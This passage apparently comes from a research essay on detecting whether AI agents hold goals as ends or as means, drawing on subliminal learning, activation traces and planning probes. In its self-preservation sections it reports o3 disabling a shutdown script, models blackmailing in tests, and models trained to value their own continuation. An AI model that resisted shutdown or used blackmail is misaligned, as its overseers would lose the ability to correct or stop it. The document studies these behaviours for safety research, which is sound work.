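The skull networks have a finite set of pixels to check, but nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so passing a set of tests never proves equivalence at level 2. For the counterfactual-dependence view, this means an agent might appear to have lost a value when it has only stopped showing it in the tested situations.

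### Preferences passed on through numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a preference from data that never mentions that preference. In one version, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest without telling it anything about cats. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

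Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. For example, a tiny network might have two weights, *u* and *v*, that both start at 0. Its preference for cats is *u*, and its number score, meaning its tendency to write a certain number, is *u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like cats raises its *u* to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so gradient descent raises them together until each is 0.5. The student now has a preference for cats of 0.5 without any training on cats. If its number score had depended on *v* and a third weight instead, *u* would have stayed at 0.

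The general argument has the same form. The teacher and student share starting weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J be a table of how much each output in the number task responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size α, changes the student's weights by about αJᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is α‖Jd‖², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the number task.

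Later studies disagree about when the effect occurs:

- *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because the student otherwise lacks the structures that link a particular bias to a particular pattern of numbers.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that they need not share starting weights, earlier training data, size or even architecture.
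- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, find that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments it disappears when all the weights can change.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports transfer without LoRA. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. That study uses models that have not yet had chat training, and in one of its settings the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than a list of sampled numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) states more cautiously that researchers see the effect most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model.

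The effect can also depend on a few words in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the version of Qwen that Nief and colleagues used mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 50.4% in their strongest setting with Qwen's usual opening instruction, but 12.9% when they removed that instruction. They also switched the weights added in fine-tuning on and off at particular words. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the weights were on only at the word "Qwen", and very little remained when they were on everywhere except that word.

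A student of the wolf-loving teacher and a student of an ordinary one match only approximately, even when producing lists of numbers, because the numbers they learned from differ slightly. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the teacher's preference no longer passes to the student if training skips the places where the teacher's choice of number differs from another model's.

A complete log of the student's training would contain only numbers. Explaining the student's liking for wolves would also require knowing how the teacher came to produce those numbers. Supporters of the causal-history view must therefore decide how far back a value's history goes, even when the value has an obvious present effect.

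*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the teacher's influence on the student to a single pattern in the teacher's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Removing the pattern while the teacher wrote its data almost eliminated the effect on the student. Adding the pattern to a model with no instruction about animals was enough to produce the effect.

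### Reading past training from activations

If training leaves such patterns behind, someone without the training data may be able to find them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed random web text to a fine-tuned model and to the model it came from. They took only the first five words or word-pieces of each text, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences over 10,000 texts.

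The average difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, although the web text was unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Amplifying the difference while the model wrote turned its answers to unrelated requests into something like baking manuals.

To measure how informative these traces were, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models. GPT-5 identified the general purpose in 91% of cases when it had the traces and could put five questions to each model and its original, but in only 39% when it had fifty questions and no traces. It also identified the preference for cats in a student model from the subliminal learning experiments without asking any questions.

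The traces were much weaker when the training was less narrow. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made them considerably harder to read, and with equal amounts, GPT-5 on average failed to identify even the general topic. At that ratio, some of the models had also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Broad chat training left few readable traces or none. Failing to find a trace with this method therefore doesn't show that the training left nothing in the weights.

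*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds another kind of trace in inoculated models. Prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back most strongly when they produce activations similar to those in the original training context. Similarity of activations predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording. The training context still affects these models because they process some new prompts as if they were in that context.

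Neither kind of trace shows whether an agent values something as a means or as an end. A trace of baking shows that baking was in the training data. But if an agent learned to bake in order to earn a reward for selling cakes, the same trace could appear whether it now values baking as a means or as an end.

### Plans in an agent trained without a model

Evidence that an agent represents one thing as leading to another would be more relevant. We might expect to find this only in agents whose designers gave them a model to search. *Model-free* learning, such as temporal-difference learning with a table, provides no such model and no planning procedure.

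Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model-free agent can still learn to plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps.

They established this in three steps. They first used *probes*, simple programs trained to detect a particular concept in a network's activations, to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then followed how plans formed inside the agent. Finally, they altered the plans directly and found that the agent's behaviour changed. This last step is important because a probe can detect information that does not affect the agent's choices, as with the belief maps of Yau and colleagues.

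Two further findings support the interpretation. The plans appeared at the same stage of training at which the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving, as we would expect of an agent that plans. The procedure resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

If a Sokoban agent's critic stores a value of 0.81 for some position, we can learn no more about means and ends from that number than we could in the corridor. But the rest of the network may represent a certain push as a step towards getting a box onto its square. Two agents could then match at level 3, with the same behaviour and the same critic, while only one had a plan that connected the push to getting the box onto its square. A functionalist who saw no means and ends in a three-number table would have much more structure to examine here.

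Bush and colleagues studied how one type of agent works and did not compare agents with different rewards. Their interventions show that plans guide the agent's moves. To show that the agent values a push only as a means, we would also need something like a devaluation test, with getting the box onto the square as the outcome, because an agent could plan well and still pursue a fixed target after it had lost its value.

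### Two trainers and one network

All these methods require that training has left something in the network to find, and in some possible versions of CoinRun it would not. Suppose one agent's training script gives 10 points for touching the coin, and another's gives 10 points for reaching the last square before the wall. If the coin is always on that square, both scripts give the same rewards at the same moments. If the two agents also start with the same weights and receive the same random draws, every update is the same, and they finish training with identical weights.

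The agents are then equivalent at level 4. Connecting both to the same script would make them equivalent at level 5. A defender of selected-effects theory could still say that the first agent's habits persisted because they led to the coin and the second's because they led to the square. No experiment could support or undermine this claim. Moving the coin would affect both agents in the same way, and subtracting one network's activations from the other's would give zero everywhere.

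Even this pair is less extreme than the corridor agents, which received their rewards in different rooms. Since different training almost never gives large networks identical weights, researchers can't expect to produce a neural version of the corridor by training alone. They can find out how often different histories leave different traces, but not whether history matters in an agent that carries no trace of it.

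## What each view implies for detecting terminalized goals

An investigator who looks for terminalized goals needs evidence that a goal began as a means and that it is now an end. Even a functionalist needs training records, or copies of the agent saved during training, to establish how the goal began. The three views differ over what would establish that it is now an end.

### Finding a value's role in present computation

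A functionalist who considers internal roles should check whether the agent's pursuit of the suspected goal still depends on its representation of something further. Take an agent that collects keys to open doors. An investigator could use probes to find where the network represents keys and doors, then alter its representation of the door. If the agent's plans no longer include the key, the key is a means. If the agent keeps planning routes to the key, and plans a new one when something blocks the first, that is good evidence that the key is an end. To show that the goal had terminalized, the investigator would also need to find that the same alteration removes the key from the plans of a copy saved earlier in training.

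Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is a poor guide to goals. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or do it well because that serves some other goal. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through small grids written out as text. Using probes on the model's activations, they recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, as well as plans several steps long.

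Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent collected the key in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs.

Collecting a key when there is no door to open resembles pursuing a means that has outlived its purpose, but the tendency was weak. Without a door, the agent left the key alone in 83% of runs and reached the goal in almost 99%. The model also had no training in these grids, so it could not have first learned there to collect keys as a means. It may associate keys with progress because its training data included text about games. A functionalist could check whether the model ever plans as if the key were its destination.

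In the corridor agents, she would find no representation of the exit to alter, so she could not report either that they value the rooms as means or that they value them as ends. At level 5, she could never find a terminalized value in one agent and an instrumental one in the other, because the value would play the same role in both.

### Cutting the link and opening a new route

On the counterfactual-dependence view, the investigator should cut the link between the suspected goal and the outcomes it used to lead to, then see whether the agent still pursues it. One test is not enough, because an agent can keep pursuing the goal out of ignorance or habit.

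| Test | If the agent stops pursuing the old subgoal | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link and inform the agent, with learning off | It was a means | It may be an end, a habit or a stored forecast that the agent cannot revise |
| Turn learning on and let the agent experience the cut | It was a means with a stored value | It may be an end or a stubborn habit, or it may lead to something else the agent values |
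| Block the old route to the subgoal and open a new one | The agent had only a habit of taking the old route | It is an end, or it leads to something else the agent values |

The order of the last two tests matters. Suppose the corridor agents have internal reward circuits, and a builder moves room 2 to a separate building that can only be entered through a porch. Nothing follows room 2 any more. With learning on and a step size of 0.5, someone repeatedly walks each agent from the porch into room 2 and ends the episode there. The porch starts with a value of 0.

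| Value of the porch | End-reward agent | Room-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| After one walk | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| After two walks | 0.405 | 0.608 |
| After three walks | 0.304 | 0.709 |
| After four walks | 0.203 | 0.759 |

On the first walk, the porch's value rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 for both agents, because both still store 0.9 for room 2. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that both had learned a new means to an old end. But the end-reward agent's value for room 2 halves with every walk, and its value for the porch eventually falls too. The room-reward agent's value for the porch approaches 0.81. An experimenter should therefore let the agent experience the cut for some time before testing whether it will learn a new route.

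The test that Kenton and colleagues illustrate with the mouse is a formal version of such a cut. They prove that it finds the right ends if, among other conditions, the agent always chooses an optimal policy and never switches arbitrarily between equally good ones. Real agents break both conditions. One that learns slowly can seem indifferent to something it values, and one that changes its behaviour at random can seem to respond to a variable it doesn't care about. Kenton and colleagues also note that full precision would require infinitely many trials. A finite experiment can therefore strongly support the claim that a goal is terminalized but not prove it, especially since the goal may still be a means to something nobody thought to test.

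What a test of self-preservation in a language model can show depends on which link between means and end the experimenter cuts. *SysAdmin* (2026) describes runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a series of tasks, sometimes under a threat of termination if its pass rate fell below 70%. The model often went back to repair tasks it had failed, and did so much more often under threat. It also said it was trying to get above 70%. The comparison suggests that many of the repairs were a means of avoiding termination. To test whether the model was avoiding termination only as a means to some other goal, an experimenter would have to cut a further link, for instance by guaranteeing that another system would finish the remaining tasks equally well.

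*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, Palisade Research asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, but in only 7 of 100 when it had one. We can't tell from this drop whether o3 resisted in order to finish the problems.

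Chin also reports that Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail in one of its tests from 65% to 19% by training models on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Researchers later found other worrying behaviour, and Chin suggests that the same motive produced it. If so, the models would resemble an agent that finds a new way to reach an old subgoal. But one of the later behaviours was helping a user commit fraud, which would not help a model stay in operation or resist replacement. To support Chin's explanation, researchers would need to show that the old and new behaviours lead to the same result, and that the model chooses them for that reason.

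*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that researchers cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by a scenario's design. In one of those studies, which tested 16 models, a model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. Some models also reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interests. If the evidence does not yet establish that models preserve themselves in order to achieve other goals, it is too early to claim that they have come to value self-preservation for its own sake.

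### Keeping records during training

A defender of the causal-history view needs to know which learning process produced a value and what kept it in place afterwards. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency presupposes control and that agents acquire control by learning. An investigator who accepts this must first establish that the system learned at all, then find out what rewards the agent received and in which states, the order of its training, and where any copied weights came from.

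A list of rewards may still not be enough. In the version of CoinRun where one script rewards touching the coin and another rewards reaching the coin's square, the two scripts would produce identical lists, so the investigator would also need the scripts.

It is less clear what would count as terminalization on this view. Suppose the end-reward agent's values have settled, and its trainer then switches to the room-reward agent's training. In room 1, the temporal-difference error is now

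0.81 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = 0

The errors in rooms 2 and 3 are also zero, so the table does not change. But rewards in the rooms now sustain the values that the exit reward produced. If a value is for whatever has recently sustained it, rooms 1 and 2 have changed from means to ends, although no number in the agent has changed. If a value is for whatever first produced it, the rooms are still means, and no goal could terminalize.

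Defenders of the view should therefore prefer the version based on recent history, or they will have nothing to look for. They must then say how much training it takes for a new reward to replace an old one as what a value is for, and the zero errors provide no natural cutoff.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes a similar point about proving what happened in training. *Machine unlearning* means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model, for example when a user asks a company to delete their records. The paper argues that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights, up to a small error at each training step. A company therefore cannot prove from the weights that it has removed someone's data, and must provide auditable evidence of what it did. Such a match is unlikely to happen by accident,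 but someone might arrange one deliberately.

The same applies to reward provenance. Fine-tuning can leave traces that suggest what a model learned from, and belief maps can preserve more, but nothing in the finished system can prove its history to someone who suspects a forgery. If no records or traces survive, an investigator can never learn which history is true. Even a complete log would not settle whether the end-reward agent valued leaving the building or the reward that followed.

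### The views at each level

The next table compares two agents, one rewarded only at the exit and the other in every room. In each row, they match at the stated level but no higher. For levels 1 to 3, we imagine altered versions of the corridor agents, such as one that looks up its values and another that computes them from a model. Each entry shows whether one agent could value a room as an end while the other does not, and which test could detect this.

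| Level | Functionalist view | Counterfactual-dependence view | Causal-history view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible: try new situations and inspect the agents | Possible: cut the link, with learning off or on | Yes: consult the training records |
| 2 | Possible if internal roles count: inspect the agents | Possible: cut the link with learning on | Yes: consult the training records |
| 3 | Possible if internal roles count: inspect how each agent computes and uses its values | Possible: cut the link with learning on | Yes: consult the training records |
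| 4 | Possible if the learning rule or reward channel is part of the agent: inspect it | Possible: cut the link with learning on and each agent's own channel connected | Yes: consult the training records |
| 5 | No | No | Yes: consult the training records |

From level 2 upwards, cutting the link while learning is off can't distinguish the agents, because level 2 requires the same behaviour in every situation, including those in which someone has told them about the cut. A functionalist who follows Dennett would also answer "no" at levels 2 and 3, since the agents' behaviour supports the same interpretations.

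The last column assumes that an agent's ends are whatever its trainer rewarded, which Butlin's account does not.

The original corridor agents, each with its own reward channel, belong in the row for level 4. A functionalist finds no difference between them if their rewards come from outside scripts. If the agents have internal circuits, a functionalist can find a difference by inspecting them, and a counterfactual theorist can find the same difference with the porch test.

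### Altman's protocol for self-preservation

*Persistence Signal Detector (UCIP)* (Altman, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether an agent preserves itself as an end or only as a means. Type A agents value continued operation terminally, as part of their objective. Type B agents have some other objective that continued operation helps them achieve. Altman expects the two types to differ in the "latent organization" of their trajectories, the records of what they did and encountered, even when their behaviour looks alike.

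The simulated agents move around a 10-by-10 grid that contains a goal and a shutdown trap. Type A agents maximise the number of steps they stay switched on, and Type B agents maximise a task reward. Each type has 30 trajectories of 100 steps. Each step consists of seven numbers that record the agent's position (two numbers), its action, its reward, a safety signal, how close it is to the goal and whether it is still on.

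The protocol uses these numbers to train a Quantum Boltzmann Machine, a small statistical model that learns which combinations of inputs tend to occur. The model uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. Its eight hidden units are divided into two groups of four. The main score is the *von Neumann entropy* of one group, which measures how uncertain that group's state is when considered on its own. With natural logarithms, the score ranges from 0 for a completely certain state to 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.77 for a completely uncertain one.

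Altman interprets a high score as a sign that self-preservation is tightly connected with the rest of the encoding, as one might expect of an end. But the entropy of one part measures its entanglement with the rest only when the whole system is in a pure state, and this model uses thermal states, which generally are not pure. Two fair coins flipped separately, for example, each have the highest entropy a coin can have, though neither depends on the other. The protocol has additional checks to reject uninformative cases of high entropy, but it still classified 40% of its high-entropy controls as Type A.

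The protocol separated the two types perfectly on ordinary trajectories. Altman compared it with four standard methods. In the table, the gap is Type A's average score minus Type B's. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen Type A trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen Type B one.

| Method | Accuracy | Ranking score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Boltzmann Machine | 100% | 1.0 | 0.381 |
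| Classical restricted Boltzmann machine | 50% | 0.000 | −0.083 |
| Autoencoder | 71.7% | 0.646 | About 0.001 |
| Variational autoencoder | 63.3% | 0.613 | −0.007 |
| Principal component analysis | 50.0% | 0.471 | −0.024 |

The comparison gives little reason to think that the quantum mathematics is necessary, although Altman concludes that only the quantum model produces the signal. The classical Boltzmann machine's ranking score of 0.000 means that it gave every Type A trajectory a lower score than every Type B one, so reversing its scores would also separate the types perfectly.

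The size of the gap is also unstable. A later run with nominally the same settings gave 0.577 instead of 0.381, and two other experiments on a grid of the same size gave 0.241 and 0.863. In another experiment, Altman increased the weight that agents placed on continued operation across 11 settings. The average entropy rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.934, but only from 0.60 to 0.84, while individual trajectories had standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.37 at the two extremes. A single trajectory can therefore be a poor guide to the weight even when the average tracks it closely.

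A more basic problem is that the protocol examines only trajectories. If two agents produce identical trajectories, the same trained model must give them identical scores. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that Altman's two types behaved differently, at least in the seven recorded numbers. This is unsurprising, because one of those numbers is closeness to the goal, and an agent that only wants to stay switched on has no reason to approach the goal. Comparing the agents' average distance from the goal would be a useful baseline.

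With learning off, the two corridor agents take the same walk, so the protocol would have identical recordings and could not distinguish them. It could distinguish them using recordings made during training, when their rewards and routes differed, but it would then be relying on a training log.

Results on harder cases fit this diagnosis. When Altman tested agents built to imitate Type A behaviour, the protocol wrongly classified 40% to 75% of them as Type A, depending on how closely they imitated it, which was always above Altman's limit of 25%. The method also failed when Altman applied it without retraining to agents in a corridor of 50 squares, where the Type B agents had slightly higher scores. Altman calls the present version a research prototype that is not ready for use as a detector.

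Altman also passed the trajectories through DistilGPT2, a small language model, and found no clear difference between the types. The activations came from the language model processing the trajectories, so this test didn't inspect the agents either. A better experiment would first match the behaviour of the two types and then examine the agents' own internals. It would also need agents that learned to survive as a means and later came to treat survival as an end. Altman built in both objectives from the start, so neither type has a terminalized goal.

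Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. One should be feasible, since Altman has released the code and most of the experiments take a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

### Whether the past helps with prediction

The difference between means and ends clearly matters for prediction when it affects how an agent works now, as with the agent that Marklund and colleagues describe, which stays at an instrumental goal forever. But once we know everything about the present agent, its past has no further predictive use. Let S be the agent's complete present state, including its learning rule and reward channel. Let X be what happens to it from now on, H its history and F its future behaviour. Then

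P(F | S, X, H) = P(F | S, X)

The history affects future behaviour only through what it has left in S, so it cannot change the prediction. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe to run could reasonably ignore any supposed difference between agents at level 5, because considering it could not lead to a better outcome.

Chin's practical reason for distinguishing inner motives from responses to incentives is that engineers should fix them in different places. If the motive is inside the agent, they need to change the agent. If the behaviour comes from its situation, they can change its goals, its information, the actions open to it or how closely people supervise it. But this is a difference in present structure, so any fix that works on one of two agents at level 5 will work on the other.

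History can still matter for reasons other than prediction. A user who asked a company to delete their data may care whether the company did so, even if the model's weights would have been the same either way. This interest in what the company did is legitimate even if the two possible models have the same goals.

Training records are also useful evidence when investigators can't inspect everything. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of end-reward and room-reward agents with internal circuits. An inspector can read an agent's table but not its circuit, and she wants to know whether the agent will go back and forth forever if someone builds a storeroom beyond the exit and leaves learning on. She should give this a probability of 50% if she has only the table. If she learns from the training log that the agent trained with a room-reward circuit, and she knows that the factory replaces one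 in twenty of these circuits with the other kind after training, the probability rises to 95%. If she opens the agent and identifies the circuit, the probability becomes 0% or 100%, and the log adds no further evidence.

Investigators of large language models are nearly always like the inspector who can't see the circuit. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests how records could help them. The researchers trained models to value their own continued operation. In one set of training answers, the model explained in the first person why its continuation mattered. Another set removed this personal stake but still recommended continuation, citing operational losses.

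An auditor model then talked to each trained model for up to eight turns in new scenarios, and a judge model scored how strongly the trained model tried to preserve itself. The models trained on first-person reasons scored highest. Knowing which reasons were in the training data would therefore have helped predict how far the behaviour would spread. Both sets of answers gave reasons for continuing, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the training data gave none.

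An investigator can also use such records to choose which links between a goal and its original purpose to break. If the records show that a model learned to avoid shutdown because shutdown prevented it from finishing tasks, she should test whether it still avoids shutdown when its tasks are complete. If it does, avoiding shutdown may be a terminalized goal, and she can then check whether the model will learn a new way to stay switched on.
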